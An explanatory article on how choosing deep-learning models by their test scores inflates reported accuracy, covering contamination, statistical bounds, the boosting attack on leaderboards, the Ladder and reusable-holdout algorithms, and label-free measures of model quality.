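# Test-Set Leakage Through Repeated Model Selection in Deep Learning, and Label-Free Measures of Model Quality

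## What a test set measures, and the argument against relying on it

A test set is a collection of examples with known correct answers. The developers of a machine-learning model keep these examples out of training, then use them to estimate how often the model will be right on new data. Most claims of progress in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, rest on such scores. The estimate is fair only if nobody used the same examples to choose the model, but developers often compare many versions of a network on the test data and keep the best one. This leaks some information about the test data into the chosen model, even though it never trained on them, and its score tends to be too high. Researchers disagree about how much this matters and about one proposed remedy, judging networks without any held-out answers.

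Practitioners rely heavily on test sets partly because theory offers few practical alternatives. According to *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, mathematically guaranteeing good performance before any testing would take perhaps trillions of examples. Deep networks often do well with thousands, so practitioners train them first and test them afterwards.

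### Training, validation and test data

CIFAR-10, a widely used benchmark for image classification, contains 60,000 small labelled pictures in ten classes, including frogs, trucks and ships. The test set is 10,000 of these pictures. A developer might split the other 50,000 into 45,000 training images and 5,000 validation images. During training, an algorithm adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the network labels the training images well.

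The developer has to choose some settings, called hyperparameters, outside this process. They include the learning rate (how large each adjustment is), the number of layers, the number of epochs (passes through the data), and the random seed that determines the starting weights. Nobody knows the best values beforehand, so the developer trains perhaps thirty networks with different settings, scores each on the validation images, and keeps the one with the best score. This is called model selection, a term that also covers choosing between architectures or between checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved at different moments during training.

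The developer uses the 10,000 test images only after choosing the winning network. The network labels each image once, and the share it gets right is its test accuracy. The developer wants to know the population accuracy, which is the share of correct answers the network would give on unlimited fresh pictures from the same source, but no one can observe that number directly. Manning, the publisher of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, gives the usual reason for keeping three sets instead of two, which is that a strictly held-out test set prevents the information leaks that arise during hyperparameter tuning.

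### What the score of one model is worth

Suppose the developer settles on a single network without looking at the test images, and then scores it on them. If the images are random draws from the source, the network gets each one right with probability p, its population accuracy, so the expected share of correct answers is exactly p. The score is therefore an unbiased estimate of p, meaning that its average over many such test sets would equal p. *Generalized Resubstitution for Classification Error Estimation* (2021) notes that the estimate is unbiased regardless of the sample size or the distribution of the data.

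Any one score still differs somewhat from the population accuracy. The typical size of this difference is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n) for accuracy p and n test images. With p = 0.95 and n = 10,000, it is about 0.22 percentage points, so a score of 95.0% is compatible with a population accuracy between roughly 94.6% and 95.4%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the test set's size, as *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes for models trained without any query to the test set. With 1,000 images it would be 0.69 points, and halving it from 0.22 to 0.11 points would require 40,000 labeled images.

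The guarantee covers only images from the same source. If the classifier is later used on photographs from other cameras, or of animals in unfamiliar surroundings, its accuracy may drop even though the test score was fair. Researchers call this difference between sources distribution shift. It is easy to mistake for test-set leakage, since in both cases the model does worse in use than on the benchmark.

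### Why choosing by the score voids the guarantee

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) writes an accuracy score as the sum of the accuracy that a given choice of hyperparameters would reach on the whole population and an accidental term that depends on which images happened to be in the data set. For a network fixed in advance, the accidental term averages zero.

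Suppose the developer compares two networks on the test set. Both have a population accuracy of 95%, but one scores 95.2% and the other 94.9%, so the developer keeps the first and reports 95.2%. On a different set of 10,000 images, the second network might have scored higher, and the developer would have kept it and reported its score instead. Each network's score is an unbiased estimate of its population accuracy, but the higher of the two scores is biased upward because the developer selects whichever network happened to do better on those images. Inflation is the amount by which a selected model's test score exceeds its population accuracy, and it grows with the number of candidates.

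Most developers do more than compare finished candidates. They look at a score, change something, and test again. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a modeller who tests one classifier properly, reports an unbiased estimate with a confidence interval, and then has an idea for a second. The same test set is still available, but the modeller designed the second classifier after seeing how the first one did, so the assumption behind the analysis no longer holds. Policy by the Numbers, a Google blog, describes the same problem in competitions. A team that modifies its model in response to an earlier score creates "a dependency between the model and the holdout data" (data kept out of training), and its score on the public leaderboard can keep rising while its true performance does not. Choices that depend on earlier scores on the same data are called adaptive.

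A developer who peeks at the test set may still choose the right model, even though the reported score is inflated. According to Fregonara and colleagues, a comparison on finite data picks the better hyperparameters as long as the real difference between two settings is larger than the difference between their accidental terms. On 10,000 images, a network that is truly two points better will nearly always score higher, but one that is better by a tenth of a point may well score lower.

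### A different fault: contamination

Leakage through selection happens when developers use test scores to make choices about a model, because those choices carry information about the test data into it. In contamination, by contrast, the training data contains test examples or near copies of them, and the network can memorise their answers. FastML's *Two faces of overfitting* compares training on the test set to a teacher going over tomorrow's test in class today, so that even the weakest pupils do well from memory. It treats overusing a validation set as a separate and "more insidious" case.

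Both faults can affect the same benchmark. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) cites Barz and Denzler's finding that 3% of the CIFAR-10 test images have duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set. It separately mentions the implicit overfitting that can come from years of research on one public test set. If those 300 test images were of average difficulty, a network with 95% accuracy would get about 285 of them right without memorising them, so memorising them all would add about 15 correct answers, or 0.15 percentage points. Deleting the duplicates would remove that gain but not the effect of selection, because a developer can still pick the luckiest of thirty networks on a clean test set.

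Contamination is much harder to rule out with language models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that developers train these models on huge crawls of the internet, and that evaluators neither know nor control what the training data contains.

### The argument in four steps

The case against relying on test sets in deep learning runs as follows.

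1. Developers use test scores to tune their models.
2. A model tuned in this way carries information about the test data, so its score overstates its population accuracy.
3. Deep networks may make the problem worse, because they are so flexible and because so much trial and error goes into their design.
4. Developers should therefore measure the quality of a network without held-out labels.

Developers' use of test data for tuning is well documented. According to the Max Planck article, statisticians wanted test sets locked away, but machine-learning practitioners put them on the internet; more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10 alone. Fregonara and colleagues find tuning on test data in published code. Benchmark organisers often withhold the official test labels, so researchers tune and report on the same public "validation" split, which then serves as the test set. The official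 training example for PyTorch, a popular programming library, scores the network on that split after every epoch and keeps the best checkpoint. Facebook used the same procedure for its language model RoBERTa on GLUE, a suite of language tasks.

Few dispute that tuned models carry information about the test set. Google's teaching material *Check Your Intuition* warns beginners that every further evaluation on a test set raises the risk of fitting its peculiarities. *Why Deep Learning's Performance Data Are Misleading* (2022), a severe critique of the field's habits, goes further and counts selecting a network by its errors as part of training. It objects to calling test data "unseen" when whoever selected the network had seen how each candidate performed on them. The open question is how much test information the models carry. Fregonara and colleagues note that in theory a hyperparameter is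 no different from any other parameter set at training time, but that in practice hyperparameters usually affect a model only globally, and developers try only a handful of configurations. Thirty trials leave much less room for fitting 10,000 particular images than millions of freely adjustable weights do.

The claim about deep networks in particular has weaker support. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* reports a "lingering suspicion" that deep learning has overfitted to the standard vision test sets, and observes that a typical network has more weights than training examples and labels nearly all of those examples correctly. But that observation concerns training data, and extending it to test data that the network never trains on takes a further argument. *Proper evaluation protocols*, from François Fleuret's lecture notes on deep learning, offers a more direct reason. It lists selecting random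 seeds and repeatedly tuning settings and architecture until the test result looks good as bad practices, and a deep network gives its developer many such choices to adjust.

The conclusion is the part of the argument most open to challenge, because someone can accept every earlier step and still prefer another remedy. *Why Deep Learning's Performance Data Are Misleading* strongly opposes test-set selection, but it asks for better use of labels. It demands that authors report at least the average error over all the networks they trained, and that they evaluate the luckiest one on a separate test set. Engineers in industry can also collect fresh data, as *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* notes. To support the conclusion, one must also show that these remedies cost too much or come too late, and that a measure without held-out labels would do better.

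### Who wants to do without labels, and why

A label-free, or unsupervised, metric measures model quality without held-out correct answers. Charles Martin, a machine-learning consultant with a background in theoretical physics, has made the plainest case for using one to avoid leakage. He proposes estimating a network's quality from its weights. In *Power Laws in Deep Learning* (2018), Martin wrote that each time developers look at the test data and then retrain, they risk overtraining the network. Two blog posts followed within weeks. *Don't Peek* (2018) suggested that developers could compare hyperparameter settings by a statistic of the weights, and *Don't Peek part 2* (2018) explained why: anyone who peeks at the test data risks "leaking information into the model". The posts assert this risk without measuring it, and they do not argue that it is greater for deep networks than for other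 models.

*Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set* (Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to the full argument against relying on a test set. Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues write that researchers design deep networks mostly by trial and error and, because the test set is usually visible, keep modifying the network until it works on that set. They consider overfitting to the test data "almost impossible" to avoid, though the abstract of the conference version calls it only "of concern". An alternative is a sequestered test set held by a third party, but they object that it gives developers a score only once every several months, and that many such sets do not last because somebody has to pay to maintain and update them. Their own method passes the labelled training images through the network, computes how strongly its internal units correlate with one another, and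 summarizes the pattern in two numbers. A linear formula uses these numbers to predict the gap between training and test performance.

Other reasons for judging models without a test set have little to do with leakage. In a 2022 interview on the Practical AI podcast, *Evaluating models without test data*, Martin explained the origins of WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that inspects a network's weights. Clients had wanted models that generate text, but there was no test set for generated text, so someone had to read the output and decide whether it looked human. For search engines, the real test is whether people click, and running a live experiment to find out is very expensive. Labelled data can cost millions of dollars, and so can the brute-force search for good hyperparameters. By then developers could also choose from more than 50,000 pretrained models on the sharing site Hugging Face,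 with little to guide them. The danger of "peeking at the test data" came up only in passing. *Fantastic DNN Classifiers and How to Identify them without Data* (2023) starts from the problem that outsiders cannot check a published accuracy if the test data were never released.

A metric has to meet a very different standard for each of these motives. A company that has no labelled data of its own and thousands of downloadable models to choose from benefits from any metric that beats guessing. A researcher who has 10,000 labelled images and distrusts them only because others have used them before needs a metric whose errors are smaller than the inflation it would remove. The proposed metrics also still depend partly on test labels. Martin's evidence in 2018 was that the weight statistics of well-known networks correlated with their reported test accuracies, and Corneanu and colleagues have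 to fit their formula to networks whose test performance they already know.

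## How reported scores leak test data, and rules that limit the leak

Whether a label-free metric is worth using depends partly on how much selection inflates an ordinary test score. This inflation is easiest to calculate when a developer trains many networks, scores them all on one test set and reports the best score.

### Choosing the best of many models

Suppose that all k networks have a population accuracy of exactly 95%, so choosing between them gains nothing, and that their errors on the 10,000 test images are independent. Each score is then approximately a draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 95% and a standard error of 0.22 points. On average, the higher of two draws lies 0.56 standard errors above the mean, the highest of 100 lies 2.5 above it, and the highest of 10,000 lies 3.85 above it. The best of 100 networks therefore scores about 95.55%, and the best of 10,000 scores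 about 95.84%. These scores overstate the networks' accuracy by about 0.55 and 0.84 points.

Training a hundred times as many networks adds only 0.3 points, because very lucky draws from a normal distribution are rare. For large k, the average maximum grows roughly like √(2 ln k) standard errors. Real inflation is usually even smaller, because networks trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores rise and fall together. When the candidates differ in quality, part of the winner's lead also comes from being a better network.

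### A guarantee for models fixed in advance

These figures are averages, and a developer may want a limit that holds even with bad luck. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on competition leaderboards, state the standard one. It combines two facts. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of n independent outcomes strays from its expected value. For a single model chosen without the test data, the probability that test score and population accuracy differ by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). With k such models, the probability that at least one of them strays that far is at most the sum of the k separate probabilities, which is 2k exp(−2ε²n). Mathematicians call this second step a union bound. Setting the result equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

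ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 images and a 5% chance of failure, ε is 1.4 points for one model, 2.0 for 100, 2.5 for 10,000 and 3.0 for a million. These limits are wider than the average inflation, partly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest case, a model that is right half the time. The error is of order √(log k / n), so the number of models that can be scored to a given precision grows exponentially with the size of the test set. Blum and Hardt also prove that no estimation method can improve on this order in general.

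The limit holds for all k models at once, so the developer may look at every score and keep whichever network did best. It applies in full to someone who writes down 1,000 hyperparameter settings, trains a network with each, and only then opens the test set. In the empirical sciences, specifying the exact experiment ahead of time like this is called pre-registration. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes it as the standard proposal for dealing with adaptive choices. Pre-registration suits neural network development poorly, because developers mostly learn what to try next from what has just failed.

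### What changes when choices depend on earlier scores

Adaptive choices invalidate the first step of the derivation, because Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a model that does not depend on the test images. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) shows how to repair the derivation and how much this weakens the bound. The argument assumes a developer who always reacts to the same scores in the same way. The first network is fixed. It can classify anywhere from 0 to n of the n test images correctly, so it has n + 1 possible scores, each of which leads the developer to build a particular second network. Each possible score of that network leads to a particular third network, and so on. All the networks that could arise over k tests form a tree with fewer than (n + 1)^k members.

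This tree depends on the developer's habits and not on the test images, so one could in principle draw it before collecting the images. The models in it therefore count as fixed in advance, and the union bound applies to all of them. Replacing k with (n + 1)^k in the bound changes log k to k log(n + 1), so the guaranteed error becomes of order √(k log(n + 1) / n). For thirty networks and 10,000 images, the limit rises from 1.9 points to 11.8. For 1,000 networks it exceeds 60 points, which is too large to be useful.

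A weak guarantee might only mean that the proof is loose, not that anything goes wrong in practice. Settling this requires an example of a developer whose adaptive choices inflate a score as fast as the guarantee allows.

### The boosting attack

Blum and Hardt describe a competition whose test set has, say, 10,000 examples from two equally common classes. A participant knows none of the correct labels but can submit lists of labels and see their scores.

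1. Submit 1,000 lists of labels, each filled in by coin flips. Every list scores close to 50%, typically within half a point either way.
2. Reverse every label in each list that scored below 50%. A list with a score of 49.6% becomes one that would score 50.4%.
3. For each test example, take the majority vote of the 1,000 lists, and submit the result.

The final list scores about 60% on the test set but 50% on fresh examples, where it is still a list of coin flips. The reversal in the second step comes from the program published with a later analysis, *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017). In the original version, the participant discards the losing lists instead of reversing them, which leaves about half as many voters and a score of about 57%.

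After the reversal, the lists are right on an average of 50.4% of the test examples. Each example therefore gets about 504 correct votes out of 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. Because the average is 4 votes above half, the majority is right about 60% of the time. Each list contains little information about the test labels, but voting combines the small advantages of all 1,000 lists while most of their random errors cancel.

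As long as k is well below n, the inflation from k lists is about 0.32 × √(k/n), so four times as many submissions double it. The square root arises because the typical advantage of one list is proportional to 1/√n, which gives the right answer a lead proportional to k/√n votes across k lists. The random spread of k votes is proportional to √k, and dividing the lead by the spread gives √(k/n). The table shows, in percentage points, how far worthless submissions can rise above 50% on 10,000 binary labels.

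| Submissions | Best single list, on average | Limit for lists fixed in advance (95% confidence) | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 28.8 |

The vote exceeds the limit because it was not one of the lists that the participant had fixed in advance. Attacks of this kind need very little adaptivity. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) point out in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that all the submissions are independent of one another except the last, which combines them.

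Rounding the scores does little to limit the leak. Blum and Hardt's proof still holds as long as the rounding error is no larger than about 1/√n, which is one percentage point for 10,000 examples. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, was rounding to five decimal places at the time. The participant also doesn't need to know which examples determine the public score. In one simulation with 12,000 labels, a hidden 4,000 determined that score. The final list scored well on those 4,000 and stayed at chance on the other 8,000.

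Hardt and Recht note that the attack resembles the routine practice of building an ensemble, a combined model that takes a vote among several networks. No honest developer submits coin flips, but a team that picks the members of its ensemble by their test scores carries out a mild version of the attack. The attack shows what can happen in the worst case, and that the poor guarantee for adaptive choices is not just an artefact of the proof.

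### Limits that apply to every scoring rule

The boosting attack works when the organiser reports exact or nearly exact scores. The organiser could instead add random noise or use a more sophisticated reporting rule. Two theoretical papers set limits on what any rule can achieve.

Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, consider a program that holds n examples and answers questions about the population they came from. Each question asks what share of the population has some property. Asking for a model's accuracy is one such question, because accuracy is the share of examples the model labels correctly. If an analyst fixes all the questions beforehand, the program can answer exponentially many of them accurately just by reporting averages over its examples. They prove that if the analyst may choose each question after seeing the previous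 answers, no program that runs in a practical amount of time can stay accurate for more than about n³ questions. The proof assumes, as much of cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

The proof describes an attack on the program, using a technique invented to trace pirated films. A distributor marks each customer's copy differently, so that a pirated version reveals who supplied it, even if several customers have mixed their copies. In the proof, the potential examples correspond to the customers. The analyst asks roughly n² carefully designed questions, and the pattern of accurate answers identifies one of the examples that the program holds. The analyst then leaves this example out of the next batch of questions and identifies another. After nearly n rounds, only a handful of unknown examples remain, too few to represent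 the population, and the analyst can easily find a question that the program answers badly. Encryption prevents the program from using what the questions reveal about the rest of the population.

Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lower the limit to the order of n² questions by using a more efficient code, which traces all the examples in a single run. This limit is essentially tight, because a method that adds noise to its answers was already known to handle about n² questions. They also prove, without any cryptographic assumption, that when each example has on the order of n² attributes, even a program with unlimited computing power fails after about n² questions.

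For a test set of n = 10,000 examples, n² is 100 million. Exact scores can lose all value after about n adaptive questions, or 10,000, so adding noise helps a great deal. According to Feldman and colleagues, noise lowers the worst-case error after k questions from the order of √(k/n) to roughly k^(1/4)/√n. The analyst in these proofs is far more dangerous than a developer, since the analyst knows the whole population and sets out to defeat the program. In practice, an organiser cannot promise accurate answers to every question forever, and has to decide which answers to withhold.

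### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt withhold the scores of models that do not set a record. They reason that a competition leaderboard only has to be right about the best entry so far. They define the leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the displayed score and the population accuracy of the best model submitted by then. The limit of n² questions does not apply to this more modest goal. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows when scores are accuracies.

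1. The organiser chooses a step size η, for example half a percentage point.
2. For each submission, the organiser computes the test score without revealing it.
3. If the score beats the displayed record by more than η, the organiser displays it as the new record, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise the organiser displays the old record again.

Suppose the record is 95.0% and the step is half a point. A network that scores 95.3% leaves the record unchanged, and its developer learns only that it did not exceed 95.5%. A network that scores 95.6% changes the record to 95.5%, and the next one has to exceed 96.0%.

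The guarantee follows from the tree of possible networks. Each new record is at least η higher than the last, so the display can change only about 1/η times, which is 200 times for a half-point step. When a submission does not change the display, the developer sees the same score as before and the tree does not branch. A short list of when the record changed, and to what value, is therefore enough to identify any network in the tree. A union bound over this much smaller tree shows that, with a well-chosen step, the leaderboard error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the participants follow. The number of submissions, k, again appears only inside a logarithm, but the error shrinks with the cube root of n instead of the square root.

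The guarantee is weak for realistic sizes. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, the expression comes to about 12 points before multiplying by the unknown constant. The boosting attack gains only 10 points against exact scores. The guarantee has an advantage over exact scores only in much longer contests. With a million submissions, the expression rises to just 13 points, while exact scores would carry no guarantee.

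The practical case for the Ladder therefore rests on experiments. In these, Blum and Hardt used a parameter-free version that doesn't require choosing a step. It compares a new submission with the best one so far, example by example, computes the standard deviation s of the differences, and requires an improvement of more than s/√n. If two networks differ in correctness on 200 of 10,000 images, the required improvement is about 0.14 points, or 14 images. This amounts to a significance test at roughly the 15% level, although Blum and Hardt call its use mainly heuristic, since the submissions are adaptive and the rule doesn't correct for the number of tests. In the simulation with 4,000 public labels, the boosting attack gained no more against this version than the luckiest of k random lists would. Once a random list has set a record, later ones become less and less likely to beat it, and the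 attacker soon stops receiving any information. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. This shows that the rule is usable, but it doesn't test how well the rule protects against overfitting, because little had occurred in that competition.

Two later papers found weaknesses in the Ladder. In one of them, Hardt devised an attack that makes it keep revealing new scores. Many test sets contain easy examples whose labels a participant already knows with near certainty. The participant can get some of these wrong on purpose at first and correct a few more with each submission, so that each one sets a record and reveals a new score. Hardt proved that no rule of the Ladder's type, which displays something close to the true test score whenever it displays anything new, can reduce the leaderboard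 error below the order of n^(−1/3). His remedy, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise to both the comparison and the displayed score, and guarantees an error of order n^(−0.4). For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates correspond to 4.6 and 2.5 percentage points. In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n largely neutralised the attack. For 10,000 examples, that is three percentage points, enough to hide most of the differences between competing networks.

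The other weakness is that participants can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that with M accounts the organiser needs on the order of M/ε³ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to keep the error within ε. For an error of one percentage point, that is about a million examples per account. Blum and Hardt foresaw this problem and suggested running one copy of the algorithm for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that the organiser does not need to know who is behind an account.

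### The reusable holdout

A leaderboard suits a contest, but a developer also wants feedback on models that set no record. For this case, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose an algorithm called Thresholdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They reason that the training data already provide a score for every model, so the developer needs the holdout set, their term for the test set, only to find out when the training score is misleading. Thresholdout takes a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. For each model the developer asks about, it does the following.

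1. It computes the model's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than T plus a little random noise, it returns the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score plus random noise, lowers the budget by one and draws fresh noise for the threshold.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With a threshold of four points, a developer whose model scores 97% in training and 95% on the holdout set receives the answer 97% and learns only that the two scores are close. If the model scores 99% in training and 92% on the holdout set, the answer might be 92.4%, which uses one unit of the budget. The noise in the threshold stops a developer from working out the exact holdout score by testing many models near the boundary.

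The guarantee comes from differential privacy, which was developed to protect people whose records are in a database. A procedure is differentially private if replacing any single record hardly changes the probability of any output. When answers about a holdout set have this property, they depend very little on any one example, so a developer who knows only the answers cannot fit a model to the examples' peculiarities. The property holds through any number of adaptive steps, though it weakens gradually. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance τ of the population value until the developer has asked about B models that overfit the training data. The total number of questions can be exponential in n, but B must grow more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this quadratic limit on "bad" hypotheses as a limitation of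 the method.

The paper also contains an experiment on data without any signal. Dwork and colleagues generated a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each. Every example had 10,000 attributes drawn at random from a normal distribution and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could have a population accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst followed a common recipe:

- compute how strongly each attribute correlates with the label, in the training set and again in the holdout set;
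- keep the attributes whose two correlations have the same sign and are both larger than chance alone would typically produce;
- from these, select the 500 with the largest training correlations and let them vote on the label.

The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout set, but 50% on a fresh sample. This is worrying because most practitioners would take the agreement between the first two scores as evidence that the classifier works. The mechanism is the same as in the boosting attack, with attributes in place of random lists, but this analyst does not intend to cheat. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation, which rotates the roles of training and test data, would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to select the attributes and to judge the result. When the analyst could access the holdout set only through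 Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak real connection with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout.

With the threshold of 0.04 used in the experiment, an answer can be off by four points whenever the training and holdout scores agree to within four points. That error is small enough for telling 63% from 50%, but too large for ranking networks that differ by a few tenths of a point. Deep networks would also use up the budget quickly. A network that labels all its training images and 95% of the holdout images correctly has a gap of five points, which exceeds the threshold, so nearly every question about such networks would use up a unit. This could be avoided because the theorem allows the first estimate to come from any other source, such as a separate validation set, instead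 of the training score.

Finally, the proof requires far more data than is usually available. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten, a tolerance of five points and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's formulas require a holdout set of about 70 million examples. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof "are not intended for direct application", and their experiment used much milder settings, with 10,000 examples and no proven guarantee. They also describe a stricter rule, SparseValidate, which returns only pass or fail. Its guarantee holds because a history with few failures can be written down in few bits.

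### Fresh test sets and capped submissions

Collecting a fresh test set after every adaptive choice keeps every score unbiased, but it requires paying for new labels each time. Dwork and colleagues describe this as the only approach previously known to be safe. An organiser with a fixed supply of 10,000 images could divide them into 100 batches and use each batch once, but a score on 100 images has a standard error of 2.2 points for a network with 95% accuracy. In general, dividing n examples among k models produces errors of order √(k/n), the same order as the error from the boosting attack. Dividing the data always produces errors of this order, whereas reusing the whole set does so only if somebody behaves like the attacker.

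Replacing a test set occasionally takes fewer resources, and researchers do it, though usually for reasons other than limiting leakage. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) reports that new versions of a benchmark tend to appear once the community considers the task solved or can make no more meaningful progress on it, and that they are meant to fix faults or raise the difficulty. SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, got a second version in this way, and QMNIST offered a larger and more accurate replacement for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The timing depends on how high the scores are rather than how often people have used the test set, and most of the selection has already happened by the time a new version appears.

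Some researchers have tried to renew benchmarks continuously. In a dynamic benchmark, people collect new examples that current models get wrong, developers train models on them, and the cycle repeats. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that progress under this scheme can stall after a few rounds. Examples picked because existing models fail on them are also not a random sample from a population, so a score on them does not estimate population accuracy.

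An organiser can cap the number of submissions, k, without collecting new labels. But the worst-case inflation grows with √k, so halving it requires cutting submissions to a quarter. If a competition with 10,000 binary public labels allowed five submissions a day for sixty days, one participant could still gain about 5.5 points with the boosting attack, and more with extra accounts. Blum and Hardt count caps and rounding among the "poorly understood heuristics" that competitions rely on.

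Kaggle, as described in 2015, combined a cap on submissions with a fresh test set that it used only once. It divided the test examples into two parts. Scores on one part appeared on the public leaderboard during the competition, and scores on the other decided the final ranking after submissions closed. Participants received no feedback from the second part while they were making choices, so they could not fit their submissions to it. The best final score still benefits from the luck of picking the best of k entries, but this effect grows only with √(log k). The public scores can still be inflated, and researchers can measure the leak by comparing them with the final scores. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used data from over one hundred Kaggle competitions to study this kind of overfitting in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*.

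Organisers have thus adopted the simple measures more readily than the ones with proofs. In 2019, four years after the Ladder and the reusable holdout appeared, Feldman and colleagues observed that the standard holdout method was still widely used in benchmarks, competitions, scientific research and product testing. They added that it would probably be much less useful if the worst case were typical. One obstacle to using the Ladder or the reusable holdout is that both need somebody to keep the labels secret and answer every query. That is no longer possible for a benchmark such as CIFAR-10, whose test labels are already on the internet.

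## Why deep networks might leak more

The theoretical bounds depend on how many scores a developer sees and how the developer reacts to them, so they are the same for a deep network and a logistic regression. If deep networks leak more in practice, either their developers must consult the test data more often, or more of the difference between candidates' scores must be due to chance.

### What developers choose by test score

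The recipe for training a network can matter as much as its architecture. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) tried numerous training settings on ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier from 2015, without changing its architecture. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, rose from 75.3% with the original recipe to 80.4% with theirs. Such a recipe fixes around thirty settings, including the learning rate, the weight decay (which keeps weights small), the number of epochs and the ways of distorting training images. The standard error on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images is about 0.18 points, so luck could explain a difference of a few tenths of a point between two recipes, but not a gain of five points. Wightman and colleagues count overfitting from picking the best of many settings as part of the noise in any reported accuracy.

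Other developers then copy the recipe or download the trained weights, and so inherit choices that somebody else made using the same images. A team that runs a single experiment on ImageNet may report a score that depends on hundreds of earlier comparisons.

Developers often leave the choice of checkpoint to a script. PyTorch's ImageNet example keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score. By default, it chooses among 90 checkpoints and loads no third data set for a final score. NVIDIA's training script also stores the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. *Compress classifier*, a sample program for shrinking image classifiers, borrows its main flow from the PyTorch example. *Don't stop me now* (2026) points out that when developers stop training early, they are in effect using the validation signal to pick one network from the per-epoch checkpoints.

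The choice of when to stop training can matter as much as the method under study. In adversarial training, a network learns from images that an algorithm has altered to fool it. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* found that stopping early matched the gains of almost all recent improvements to this technique. A researcher who picks the best epoch for a new method but not for the baseline could mistake the effect of stopping early for the effect of the method.

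In language research, developers usually choose between fine-tuning runs, which train a pretrained model a little further on one task. For *BERT* (2018), Google's researchers tried four learning rates on each GLUE task. The larger model was sometimes unstable on small data sets, so they also restarted it with several seeds. They kept whichever model did best on the development set, the field's term for a validation set. This is ordinary model selection as long as the final score comes from GLUE's test set, whose labels the organisers keep secret. *Syntactic Structure Distillation Pretraining For Bidirectional Encoders* (2020) searched more widely, with 50 configurations per task, including five seeds.

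Some papers report the development score itself. *Token Dropping for Efficient BERT Pretraining* (2022) tested 35 combinations of learning rate and epochs on a baseline model, fine-tuned every model with the four best, and took the best validation result. *Shatter* (2021) describes rerunning a task if its score was worse than average, and showing a better run. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT with newer models using published validation results, including those of RoBERTa, whose developers had chosen checkpoints on the same development sets.

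Prompts have added another way for test sets to leak. *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026) treats rewording a prompt after a disappointing test score as hyperparameter tuning on the test set. Unlike a learning rate, which is a single number, a prompt can vary in its wording, examples, language and even line breaks, so the trials have no natural end. The post shows two prompts for the same ten planning tasks, which its author reached by fiddling in opposite directions with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model solved 30% of the tasks with one prompt and 80% with the other. The better prompt asks the model to narrate a story, which a reader could easily have expected to do worse. The five-task gap could be partly luck, but a reviewer who sees only the final prompt cannot tell how much, or how many versions were discarded. One remedy the post suggests is to publish a second score for a paraphrase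 of the prompt, which would not benefit from a lucky phrasing.

Developers also tune without realising it. For example, *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2024) describes users who try different ways of preparing their data, such as filling in missing values, and may fail to report this or allow for it in the evaluation. The number of comparisons is then unknown, so nobody can apply a bound that depends on it.

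### Networks can fit random labels

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that standard deep networks can reach almost zero training error even when the training labels are random. A model with few parameters cannot do this, so if it fits its training data well, it has probably learned a real pattern, and its developer can rule out many bad settings without held-out data. A deep network can fit the training data almost perfectly with good or bad settings, so its developer needs held-out scores to tell them apart.

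Random-label fitting also gives developers a reason to choose the number of epochs by held-out score. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, networks can fit wrong labels only after many training iterations, so stopping early helps when some labels are wrong or inherently uncertain. When the labels are clean and the classes are truly separable, early stopping tends not to improve results significantly, and a higher score at the chosen epoch is more likely to be luck.

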